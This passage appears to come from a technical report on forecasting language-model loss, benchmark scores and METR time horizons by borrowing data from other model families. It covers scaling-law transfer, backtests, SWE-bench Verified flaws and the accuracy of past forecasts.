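For OLMo, the losses of a 1-billion-parameter model predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1 per cent. Values borrowed from other families worked reasonably well for most families, though less well than the family's own values. One exception was T5-Pile, which has a different architecture from the rest. Predictions were also worse for the largest models. The error for OPT's 175-billion-parameter model was 37 per cent when predicted from a model with 8.7 billion parameters, 25 per cent from one with 13 billion and 15 per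 cent from one with 30 billion. By comparison, assuming that the target model would do no better than the best smaller model gave an average error of 18 per cent across the families.

### Why the wrong coefficients can give the right loss

The method can work even when the borrowed coefficients are wrong. In an invented example, a model family's true size coefficients are A = 400 and α = 0.34, and the rest of the loss is 2.0 for both a 1-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter one. Their losses are 2.35 and 2.18. A forecaster has measured the small model's loss and uses size coefficients borrowed from another family to predict the large model's loss.

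| Size coefficients used | Predicted loss at 7 billion | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A = 400, α = 0.34 (both right) | 2.18 | 0% |
| A = 60, α = 0.25 (both wrong) | 2.22 | 1.8% |
| A = 60, α = 0.34 (only α right) | 2.32 | 6.6% |
| A = 400, α = 0.25 (only A right) | 1.48 | 32% |

The second row does well for two reasons. First, the forecaster fits E to the small model's actual loss, so E absorbs any constant error in the size term, and only the difference between the size terms at 1 billion and 7 billion parameters affects the prediction. Second, the errors in A and α largely cancel, because a smaller A makes the size term smaller and a smaller α makes it larger.

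Real families show the same kind of compensation. Choshen and colleagues found that the logarithm of A rises almost in a straight line with α, and that B and β are similarly tied together. Three combinations of the five coefficients account for 99.49 per cent of the variation between families. If ln A = c + kα, the size term becomes

A/N^α = e^c × (e^k/N)^α

When N equals e^k, the bracket is 1 and α makes no difference, so every family has the same size term. In the example, the curves for the two consistent pairs of coefficients cross at about 1.4 billion parameters. The families' curves separate slowly on either side of this point.

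A prior built from many families therefore has to treat A and α jointly. Using the average and spread of each coefficient separately would give substantial probability to combinations that no family has, like the one in the last row of the table.

The borrowed coefficients probably don't explain all of the error for OPT. In the example, the size term makes up less than a tenth of the loss at 8.7 billion parameters, so getting it wrong could hardly produce an error of 37 per cent. The erratic early losses that spoiled other OPT fits may have contributed. The distance between source and target doesn't explain the error either, because going from 30 to 175 billion parameters is proportionally a smaller jump than going from 1 to 7 billion.

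### Moving a scaling law to new data

Families also differ in what they learn from. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, isolated this difference by training models with the same architecture on six datasets, some of them ordinary web text and one entirely computer code. They trained 88 models on each, then compared pairs that had the same size and number of tokens but different data. Their formula for the relation is

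L₁ − E₁ = K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ

The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new datasets. Subtracting E leaves the part of the loss that a bigger model or more data could still remove. K sets how much larger or smaller this part is on the new data, and κ allows it to shrink at a different rate.

Across all pairs of datasets, κ stayed between 0.88 and 1.13, while K ranged from 0.55 to 1.72. The datasets therefore differed more in how much loss was left to remove than in how quickly training removed it. Fits on the smaller models extrapolated well to models trained with 20 times as much compute. When only eight models had been trained on a new dataset, a scaling law translated from another dataset could predict substantially better than one fitted to those eight models alone.

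The translation needs a slightly different loss formula. Raising a sum of two terms to the power κ generally doesn't give another sum of the same form, so the formula at the start of this section would turn into something else. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used

L = E + ((A/N)^(α/β) + B/D)^β

which keeps its shape, because κ simply multiplies the outer exponent. One consequence is that the best model size for a given amount of compute is the same on every dataset.

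The method suits a developer that keeps its architecture and changes its data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues warn that the translation would fail if the architecture or training algorithm also changed, and a forecaster using a rival's scaling law usually has to expect both changes. They also found that lower loss on one kind of text could bring diminishing benefits on another. Models trained on web text with little code improved more and more slowly on code, and were predicted to level off well short of what training directly on code would achieve.

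### From loss to benchmark scores

People who need capability forecasts rarely care about loss. One way to forecast a benchmark score is to predict the loss on the benchmark's correct answers from training compute, then convert that loss into a score. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) includes Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) among the works that use this method.

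Older models can be most useful in the second step. A developer's small test models may all score close to chance, so the developer can't use them to estimate scores at much lower losses. An older family that already has large models can provide scores at those losses. But this works only if both families get the same score at the same loss.

Other methods skip the loss and predict scores directly from training compute. They have to decide which coefficients all families share. The simplest answer comes from Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), which Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, use as a point of comparison. For each benchmark, every family follows one curve:

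score = σ(a + b log C)

C is training compute, and a and b are the same for every developer. The method can therefore make a forecast for a developer with no tested models, but it predicts equal scores for any two models trained with equal compute, even if one developer used that compute more effectively.

Suppose the average model with a given amount of compute scores 63 per cent, and ten times the compute adds 0.8 to the log-odds. The shared curve then predicts 79 per cent for any model with ten times the compute. If the developer's own smaller model scored only 50 per cent, it makes sense to start from that score, and adding the same 0.8 gives 69 per cent. The ten-point difference is a developer effect, which the second forecast assumes stays constant in log-odds as the models grow.

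**Observational scaling laws** let families differ more. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, start from the idea that a few underlying capabilities explain scores on most benchmarks:

capabilities = ν + θ log C

log-odds of the score = a + b × capabilities

Each family has its own ν and θ, which describe how efficiently it turns compute into capability. All families share a and b, so two models with equal capabilities should get equal scores on a new task even if one needed ten times the compute.

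The capabilities are weighted averages of ordinary benchmark scores. Across 77 models from 21 families, the first average explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation in scores, and the first three together explained about 97 per cent. Within a family, the first average rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it on 47 models with no more training compute than Meta's Llama 2 7B, then predicting the performance of 30 stronger ones. They used four tasks on which earlier work had found that ability appears suddenly as models grow. Predictions from capabilities were much more accurate than predictions from compute. In a separate test on long tasks for AI agents, they left out the best tenth of the models, including GPT-4, and closely predicted GPT-4's performance from models that scored more than 10 per cent lower. They also published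 their formulas in advance to check them on later models.

Ruan and colleagues could include GPT-4, whose training compute is secret, because their method only needs a model's scores on simple benchmarks. But those scores exist only once someone has trained and tested the model, so the method helps to predict a model's score on an expensive test from its scores on cheap ones, and is less useful to a developer deciding whether to train the model.

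**Sloth** is meant for that decision. It also assumes a few shared skills, and predicts each one from the planned size and data:

skill = a + b₁ log N + b₂ log D + b₃ log N × log D

Each family has its own starting level for each skill, a, but all families share the three b's and the weights that turn skills into benchmark scores. With three skills and twelve benchmarks, a new family adds three unknown numbers, whereas a separate starting level for every benchmark would add twelve. Testing one model from the family is enough to estimate the three.

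Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on 30 families by removing all but the smallest model of one family at a time and predicting the larger ones. Sloth often had a lower average error in percentage points than the alternatives, including Owen's shared curve and an adapted version of Ruan and colleagues' method. But on some benchmarks Sloth did about as well when all families also shared the parameter a, so knowing the developer adds little there.

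| Method | Shared by all families | Specific to the family | Needed for a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | Level and slope of each benchmark's curve | Nothing | Training compute |
| Ruan and colleagues | Link from capabilities to scores | Efficiency in turning compute into capability | The target's scores on simple benchmarks |
| Sloth | Effects of size and data on skills, and link from skills to scores | Starting level of each skill | Planned size and data, and one tested model from the family |

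Sloth estimates each family's starting level from that family alone and the shared slopes from all the families together, without partial pooling. With one small model per family, sharing the slopes makes sense because a slope can't be estimated from a single point. Estimating the starting level from that one model is more doubtful, because an unlucky result for it carries over in full to the forecast for the large model. Pulling the starting levels towards their average would reduce that risk.

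The starting level also changes with training after the main run. Maia Polo and colleagues treat a model and its instruction-tuned version, which is trained further to follow requests, as members of separate families. This further training raised the instruction-following skill far more than differences in size or data did, so a starting level estimated from last year's models is of little use if the developer has since changed this further training.

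Some forecasts don't even need compute or model size. In *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024) estimate a model's missing scores from those of models with similar results, much as a film service guesses what a viewer will like. Their data covered 72 models and 29 tasks, with scores for 56 per cent of the combinations. Inconsistent reporting limits any such method. In their data, different reports often gave the same model scores up to 10 percentage points apart on the same task.

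### How often scores follow a predictable curve

Most of these methods date from 2024, and later work has made it harder to trust predictions of task scores from loss. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, got worse, rose and then fell, or varied too much to show a trend.

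This is compatible with Ruan and colleagues' good results. They predicted scores from other scores and tried a handful of tasks, whereas Lourie and colleagues predicted scores from loss and counted every task in the earlier study. Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that the earlier study claimed predictability only for an average over many carefully chosen tasks. Forecasts of a broad index should therefore be more accurate than forecasts of any one benchmark.

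Lourie and colleagues also compared models trained on two public text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the two groups followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 appeared much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which group looked better. This matters for borrowing from rivals because two developers' models can have the same loss but different scores, and the size of the gap depends on the text used to measure loss.

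The same task can show different trends in different studies. Lourie and colleagues examined two studies and show three tasks, out of ten the studies shared, with different trends. In one case the trend was missing because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. A forecaster can make the same mistake by using only a rival's most recent models, which may be too similar to show how scores change.

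*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) takes a more hopeful view of loss, citing a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. In that study, models with equal loss had equal capability despite differences in size, architecture and tokenization, provided the pretraining data stayed the same. Differences in data therefore seem to be the main obstacle to reusing the link between loss and score. Reusing it is safest among one developer's models trained on the same data, and riskiest between developers who keep their data secret.

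### Learning the prior from past training runs

The methods above start from a formula and borrow its coefficients. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) instead trains a neural network on a very large number of artificial curves, so that it learns what training curves usually look like. Given the beginning of a real curve, the network produces a Bayesian probability distribution for the rest in a single step. The choice of artificial curves acts as the prior, so the forecaster doesn't have to commit to one formula.

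*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a network of this kind, LC-PFN, with language models and other forecasters on 682 real training runs. The forecasters saw the first 20 per cent of each run and predicted eight later points. The language models also saw the run's settings, a description and parts of its code.

Zhao and colleagues scored every forecast against the simplest possible one, which repeats the last observed value:

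skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of repeating the last value)

If repeating the last value misses by 0.10 on average and the forecast misses by 0.04, the skill is 0.6. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a negative skill means the forecast was less accurate than repeating the last value.

| Training runs | Best language model | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.70 | 0.66 |
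| Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs shared by the public | 0.31 | 0.07 |

On pretraining, LC-PFN used only the curve and did nearly as well as the best language model. Reinforcement learning was much harder to forecast. Its curves show rewards, which are noisy, so the last value is already a good forecast. The public runs were hard to forecast mainly because their owners had recorded too few points. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

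When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the full curves of the three past runs with the most similar settings, chosen from a collection of 1,726, its error in forecasting loss curves fell by 39 per cent. With a collection of only 17 runs, the error fell by about 10 per cent, which could have been chance. The larger collection helped because it was more likely to contain a close match.

These matches can be used without a language model. FT-PFN, another network with a learned prior, reached a skill of 0.82 with the same three curves, compared with 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Simply transferring the shape of the three curves to the new run gave 0.60.

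Zhao and colleagues also show that a test can easily make a forecasting method look better than it is. They trained one predictor on past runs, and its skill score was 0.79 when the training data included other runs from the same sweep (a set of runs in which one team varies a few settings). The score dropped to 0.28 when they removed that sweep. A developer that tests its method on near-copies of the source models will therefore be too confident about a model that differs more. Maia Polo and colleagues held out nearly the whole family for this reason.

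More source data can make forecasts worse. Zhao and colleagues trained a small language model on growing collections of public runs. It came to match the best large models on loss curves, but its skill on reinforcement learning fell from −0.08 with the smallest collection to −0.64 with the largest. Most of the added runs were pretraining runs, so the model was learning more and more from the wrong kind of source. A forecaster whose extra runs differ in kind from the target should discount them heavily or leave them out.

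Language models did have one clear advantage over scaling laws, because they could predict the effect of a design choice from a description of it. With a scaling law, someone has to train a model to measure that effect, which appears only as an unexplained difference between families. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, some with a code change that took effect only after the part of the run that the forecasters saw. From a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly picked the better run in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116. This was one simple change to one small model, so it isn't known whether language models could also predict the differences between two companies' largest models.

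## Forecasts fitted on older models and checked against newer ones

A curve can fit old models closely and still fail on new ones. Forecasters can check for this with a backtest, fitting the curve on models released up to some date and scoring it on later ones. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a backtest with far more models than Ruan and colleagues' 77. They took about 5,000 from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models (models that anyone can download), and tested about 2,400 more themselves. The models date from 2022 to 2026, and most are further-trained versions of a few dozen base models such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, so hundreds of them can share the same pretraining compute.

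### The best score that a given amount of compute can buy

Sloth and similar methods predict what a typical model will score. Zhang and colleagues instead estimated how high a developer can score with a given amount of pretraining compute if the later stages of training go well. They used the 0.98 quantile, the score that only 2 per cent of models with the same compute exceed, so about four of 200 models that share a base model should score higher.

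The single best score would be a worse target, because it tends to rise as more people try and one odd model can set it. One model built on Llama 3.2 1B scored 83 per cent on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, while the next best model with the same base scored 36. Zhang and colleagues note that an isolated spike like this can come from overfitting to the benchmark or from leaked test questions, though they didn't look into the cause.

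For each benchmark they fitted an S-shaped curve:

score at the 0.98 quantile = y₀ + L × σ(a + b log C)

C is pretraining compute. The curve starts from a floor, y₀, and flattens at a ceiling, y₀ + L. Since b can't be negative, extra compute never lowers the predicted score, but it adds less and less as the curve nears its ceiling. At 10²⁴ pretraining calculations, the predicted scores are 83 per cent on IFEval (following instructions), 54 per cent on MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) and 42 per cent on GPQA (graduate-level science).

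An ordinary least-squares fit would run through the middle of the models. To get a curve near the top, Zhang and colleagues used the pinball loss, which penalises errors unequally:

loss = 0.98 × distance, for a model above the curve
loss = 0.02 × distance, for a model below it

The fit penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below, so about 2 per cent of the models end up above the curve.

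### What a coverage error measures

Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard's models into four periods, the first covering everything up to June 2024 and the other three covering one quarter each, through March 2025. They fitted the curves on each of the first three periods and checked each fit against the next period.

Suppose 500 new models come out in the next period. If the curve still holds, 98 per cent of them, or 490, should score on or below it. If only 480 do, the actual coverage is 96 per cent, and the coverage error is 96 − 98 = −2 percentage points. The minus sign means more new models beat the curve than expected.

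On four of the six benchmarks, the coverage error stayed within two points from each period to the next: BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) and MuSR (reasoning in several steps about long stories). An error of this size can still matter. In the example, a two-point shortfall means that twice as many models beat the curve as predicted. The error can't be larger than +2, since coverage can't exceed 100 per cent, and a useless curve that no model reached would get exactly +2.

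The pinball loss penalizes such a curve because it also measures how far the models fall below the curve. Zhang and colleagues report both measures for the S-curve and for a flat line that ignores compute.

| Average over six benchmarks, on later models | Coverage error (absolute) | Pinball loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 3.6 points | 0.0062 |
| S-curve | 2.2 points | 0.0049 |

Knowing the compute reduced the pinball loss by about a fifth. A more flexible curve did no better than the S-curve.

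The backtest is easier than the forecasts people usually need. It covers only one quarter ahead, and Zhang and colleagues left out new models whose compute fell outside the range of the old ones. A developer therefore can't use it to judge whether the curve will hold for a model larger than any before it.

The models that Zhang and colleagues tested themselves cover a longer period, from April 2024 to March 2026, and include new families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. On most benchmarks, even the best of these models scored below the curves fitted to the leaderboard, whose last models date from March 2025. The main exceptions were in mathematics.

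### Why mathematics was different

On MATH Level 5, the curve fitted to the first period was too low for the second, and later models kept raising it, mainly at the high-compute end. The same happened on IFEval, to a lesser extent.

The likely reason is that MATH Level 5 and IFEval depend most on what developers do after pretraining. On MMLU-Pro, base models already score close to the 0.98 curve, so further training adds little. On the other two benchmarks, base models score far below the curve, and further training makes up much of the difference. Pretraining compute doesn't measure how good that further training is or how much extra compute it uses. When the methods improve, models with the same pretraining compute score higher and the curve moves.

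A separate fit based on model size instead of compute shows roughly how far scores moved. For models with 13 billion parameters, the 0.98 quantile rose from 3 per cent at the start of the data to 94 per cent at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro increase is compatible with a stable compute curve, because newer models of a given size usually train on more text and so use more compute.

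Leaked test problems could also raise mathematics scores. To check, Zhang and colleagues compared 90 leading models' scores on an older set of problems with their scores on AIME 2025, a competition held in February 2025. Models released after the competition did slightly better on it than their scores on the older problems predicted. The difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.15), though a modest effect remains possible.

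A curve can also be stable because the benchmark is saturated. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, scores on several of the six benchmarks jumped between the first two periods, and all six had levelled off by the third. Extra compute then made little or no difference on any of them except MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Forecasters should therefore check that scores can still rise before trusting a stable curve.

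The curve gives the top end of a prior, not its centre. Using it as the target model's 98th percentile assumes that the target is exchangeable with the models on the leaderboard. A large developer usually puts far more work into its release than a typical entrant does, so its model probably has a more than 2 per cent chance of beating the curve.

### From release date to general score to agent benchmark

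Outsiders rarely know the training compute of closed models, but they always know the release date. Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used it to predict how well AI agents would do at the start of 2026. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools.) Their forecast has two steps:

rating = c + d × release date

score = σ(a + b × rating)

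The rating is an Elo score, as in chess. People compare answers from two models without knowing which model wrote which, and their votes determine the ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of their comparisons.

In an invented example, the best model today is rated 1,300, and the best rating rises by 100 points a year. On an agent benchmark, a model rated 1,300 solves half the tasks, and each further 100 points adds 1 to the log-odds of solving a task. The best model a year from now should then be rated 1,400 and solve σ(1), or 73 per cent, of the tasks.

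The intermediate rating helps because few models have results on agent benchmarks. For one of the three benchmarks, Pimpale and colleagues had scores for only eight leading models, which METR shared with them. Many more models have ratings, so growth in the rating over time can be estimated from a large sample, and the few agent results are needed only to estimate how ratings relate to benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues used the same idea to predict scores on expensive tests from scores on cheap ones.

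Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods in a backtest on 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Two predicted benchmark scores directly from either compute or release date. The other four first predicted an intermediate score, either the Elo rating or a weighted average of benchmark results. For their forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues chose the method that predicts Elo from release date and then benchmark scores from Elo. The backtest supports those forecasts only indirectly, because the leaderboard's benchmarks consist of questions with short answers and don't test agents. They also warned that their method left out recent gains from letting models compute for longer before answering, so the forecasts might be too low.

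### Low and high elicitation

An agent's score depends on the model and on elicitation, the effort people put into getting the best out of it. They can write better instructions, supply better tools, or let the agent make several attempts and pick the best. Epoch AI considers the scaffold as important as the model's raw abilities for results on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Scores improved significantly when it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

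Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for low elicitation, meaning a general-purpose agent with little tuning, and high elicitation, meaning the best systems anyone has built. Both forecasts use the same predicted rating but convert it to a score differently.

They forecast three benchmarks:

- SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets a description of a fault and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a score of 33.2 per cent for GPT-4o with the best open-source scaffold of the time.
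- Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions.
- RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine learning engineering. A score of 0 means no improvement on the code supplied, and 1 matches human experts.

Most of the results to compare with these forecasts come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which collected the best scores at the end of 2025. It has no low-elicitation result for SWE-bench Verified, but the benchmark's team publishes one in the "Bash Only" ranking on the SWE-bench site. For this ranking, the team runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop with a command line and no other tools. Simon Willison, a software developer, reproduced the ranking in February 2026.

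| Benchmark and elicitation | Forecast for January 2026 | Score reached | Set-up and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, low | 54% | 76.8% | Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent, February 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, high | 87% | 80.9% | Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's own result, November 2025 |
| Cybench, low | 55% | No separate result | |
| Cybench, high | 66% | 82% | Without hints about subtasks, end of 2025 |
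| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, end of 2025 |

The introduction to the study rounds the two SWE-bench forecasts to 55 and 85 per cent, which makes little difference here.

The RE-Bench forecast was the furthest off. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best score to rise by 0.12 from 0.61 at the end of 2024, but it rose by 0.52. Some of that difference may come from the two missing tasks. However, Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini 3 Pro if someone had tested them, which would have made the difference larger.

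Only the high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. In There's AI For That's table of published results, *SWE-bench Verified*, the best score stayed at 80.9 per cent into February 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 then reached 87.6 per cent in April, about three months after the forecast date.

Other forecasters made the same mistake with different methods. The median forecast in the survey that Epoch AI analysed was 88 per cent for the end of 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the group's scenario predicted 85 per cent by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5 per cent. This suggests that the cause may lie in the benchmark as well as in the forecasts.

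### The flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent).

In about a third of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test fails unless the agent creates a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the problem description. In about a fifth of the problems, the tests checked for features nobody had asked for. One problem describes a single fault, but its tests cover three.

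The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6 per cent, and the forecast of 87 per cent could not have come true.

By a rough calculation, such a ceiling could have lowered the forecast by about 11 points. Epoch AI gives 55 per cent as the best score when the survey opened, before OpenAI announced o3. The forecast of 87 per cent was therefore a rise of 1.7 in log-odds, from 0.2 to 1.9. With a ceiling of 83.6 per cent, a score of 55 per cent is 66 per cent of the maximum, which has log-odds of 0.65. Adding the same 1.7 gives 91 per cent of the maximum, or a score of 76 per cent. The forecast would then have been about five points too low instead of six too high.

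But scores later rose above that ceiling. Before the audit, Epoch AI doubted that flawed problems had held scores down to about 80 per cent. It had estimated the benchmark's overall error rate at 5 to 10 per cent, and the models it had tested had together solved 87 per cent of the problems. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97 per cent in September 2026. That leaves 15 failures, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered flawed.

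Models can pass unfair tests if they have seen the answers. The problems and their solutions come from public code, which developers use for training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required and that appeared in the project's later release notes. The reviewers may also have judged some problems too harshly.

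Flawed tests lower the scores and leaked solutions raise them, but nobody has measured the two effects well enough to correct for them. So although the forecast of 87 per cent overestimated the score, it is unclear whether it overestimated programming skill. Leaked solutions probably account for some of the 76.8 per cent score, but they would have to account for more than 22 points to make the low-elicitation forecast of 54 per cent correct.

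OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. The best scores on its public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, so forecasters have little time to collect source models. Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee that a solution is good enough to use. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed solutions that had passed and would have rejected many of them. METR advises forecasters to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence among several.

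### Which step of the forecast failed

All five forecasts start from the same predicted rating. Faster improvement in the best models than the line predicted would, on its own, have made every forecast too low. That may explain part of the errors on Cybench and RE-Bench, since progress had sped up after the first reasoning models. But it can't explain why one SWE-bench forecast was too low and the other too high, so the link between rating and score must have changed for at least one of those two.

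The gap between low and high elicitation changed most visibly. Pimpale and colleagues expected it to be 33 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, but it was about four for Claude Opus 4.5. Flawed problems may account for some of this, because they limit the best systems more than the simple ones. However, Vals AI also used mini-SWE-agent to get the 97 per cent it reports for Claude Opus 5, so by then a model no longer needed an elaborate scaffold to score near the top. Developers had probably trained models to do much of what scaffolds used to do.

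The link between general ratings and ordinary benchmarks held up well enough in the backtest for Pimpale and colleagues to rely on it. The effect of elicitation did not carry over from older models to newer ones in the same way. A forecaster who adds a fixed bonus for a better scaffold, estimated on last year's models, is likely to overestimate the best systems or underestimate the simple ones. It is safer to re-estimate the bonus from the latest model tested with and without the better scaffold, and to allow for it to shrink further.

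## Predicting Claude models' time horizons from an index of benchmark scores

Benchmark scores for a new model usually appear at its release, while METR's time horizon comes later or not at all. In the meantime, a forecaster can estimate the horizon from the scores. She takes the models that have both an index score and a measured horizon, and fits a straight line:

ln h = a + b × index score

Here h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and a and b are the numbers to estimate. Because the equation uses the logarithm of h, each extra index point multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Suppose the line gives 2 hours at an ECI of 150 and 8 hours at 160. The horizon then doubles every five points, and a model with an ECI of 163 should have a horizon of 8 × 2^(3/5), or about 12 hours.

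### Forecasts from Anthropic's own index

Alexander Barry, who now leads the ECI, tried this on Claude models in the spring of 2026, using only public information. At the time he was an independent statistician who had worked for METR and Epoch AI. According to *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*, he joined Epoch AI on 25 May.

Barry (2026), in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) that adds the company's internal benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation, reports that the data cover about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so a model's AECI can't be compared directly with its ECI.

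Anthropic published the scores only as points on a chart, so Barry had to read the values off it. Anthropic also set the wrong release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 in its first chart, but this doesn't affect the forecasts, because a and b adjust to any shift or stretch of the scale. A change of benchmarks does affect them, and Anthropic calculated the index for Claude Opus 4.8 from 11 evaluations instead of 25. Barry's *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* (2026) repeated the fit with the new values, which lowered his earlier forecasts by about a sixth.

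| Model | Forecast at 50% success | Forecast at 80% success | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours, revised to 15.4 | 2.6 hours, revised to 2.2 | None by August 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours, revised to 33.8 | 5.5 hours, revised to 4.6 | Early version: at least 16 hours at 50%, 3.1 hours at 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.0 hours | 2.8 hours | None by August 2026 |

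On 8 May, after the first forecast, METR published its result for Mythos, which was "at least 16 hours". That is compatible with 40 hours, but also with 17. Barry had warned that METR couldn't confirm a horizon as long as 40 hours, because its longest task takes people 30 hours. The 80 per cent horizon was short enough to measure, and it was 44 per cent below the forecast.

Barry points out that METR tested a version from February or March, but the AECI score is for the version Anthropic launched on 7 April. The UK AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some of its cyber tests, and he thinks a similar gap in software engineering is plausible. The launch version's 80 per cent horizon would need to be 1.8 times as long as the early version's to match his original forecast, or 1.5 times as long to match his revised one. That is a large increase for a month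 or two of further training, but not absurd when the leading models' horizons were doubling about every four months. Testing the launch version would settle the question.

### Why a close fit can still predict badly

Barry reports an R² above 0.99 for the 50 per cent horizon, so the line accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. He doesn't say in the text how many models he fitted. METR's analysis from March 2026 covers eight Claude models, so a line through Claude models alone would be fitted to about eight points.

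Such a high R² is easier to get than it sounds. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* explains that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between any two measures that cover a long period with few models. It gives METR's time horizons as an example.

Suppose eight models have horizons from 4 minutes to 12 hours, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and the line predicting horizons from the index has an R² of 0.99. The models' horizons then typically differ from the line's predictions by about 20 per cent. If the line predicts 40 hours for the next model, the 90 per cent interval runs from 24 to 67 hours, assuming that the relation stays linear beyond 12 hours. If the eight models had covered only 4 to 12 hours, the same scatter would have given an R² of about 0.8.

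The strongest model in the fit has a large influence on forecasts beyond it. In the example, lowering that model's horizon from 12 hours to 7 and leaving the other seven unchanged cuts the forecast from 40 hours to 30. An error of this size is realistic. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

The measurements lie close to a line despite their wide intervals, probably because all the models attempt the same tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks moves all the points up together without spreading them out. METR notes that, for this reason, comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual horizons. A close fit is therefore evidence that the index predicts METR's results, including any errors those results share.

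### One line for all developers

Epoch AI made similar forecasts in December 2025, using its public index and models from several developers. In a news report, Mordi gives an R² of 0.92 for the fit and forecasts for three new models. METR's results for two of these models come from METR itself and from *AGI Progress Journal* (2026).

| Model | Forecast | METR's first result | Result divided by forecast |
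|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 hours | Below GPT-5.2's | Less than 1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 hours | 6.6 hours | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 hours | 4.8 hours | 1.9 |

The forecasts for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were too low by almost the same factor, so the error probably had little to do with either developer. Horizons may have begun to rise faster with the index than they did among older models. METR measured GPT-5.2 on its enlarged set of tasks, but this explains little of the error, since switching to that set raised Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by only 11 per cent.

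Epoch AI expected Gemini 3 Pro to have the longest horizon of the three, but GPT-5.2 held METR's record until Claude Opus 4.6 beat it. Google's models may do worse on METR's tasks than their other scores suggest. *tdko's Shortform* noted the same thing about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, compared with 90 for OpenAI's o3 and 80 for Claude Opus 4. Two models are weak evidence that the developer makes a difference, but a forecaster would be wise to predict somewhat below the line for a new Gemini model.

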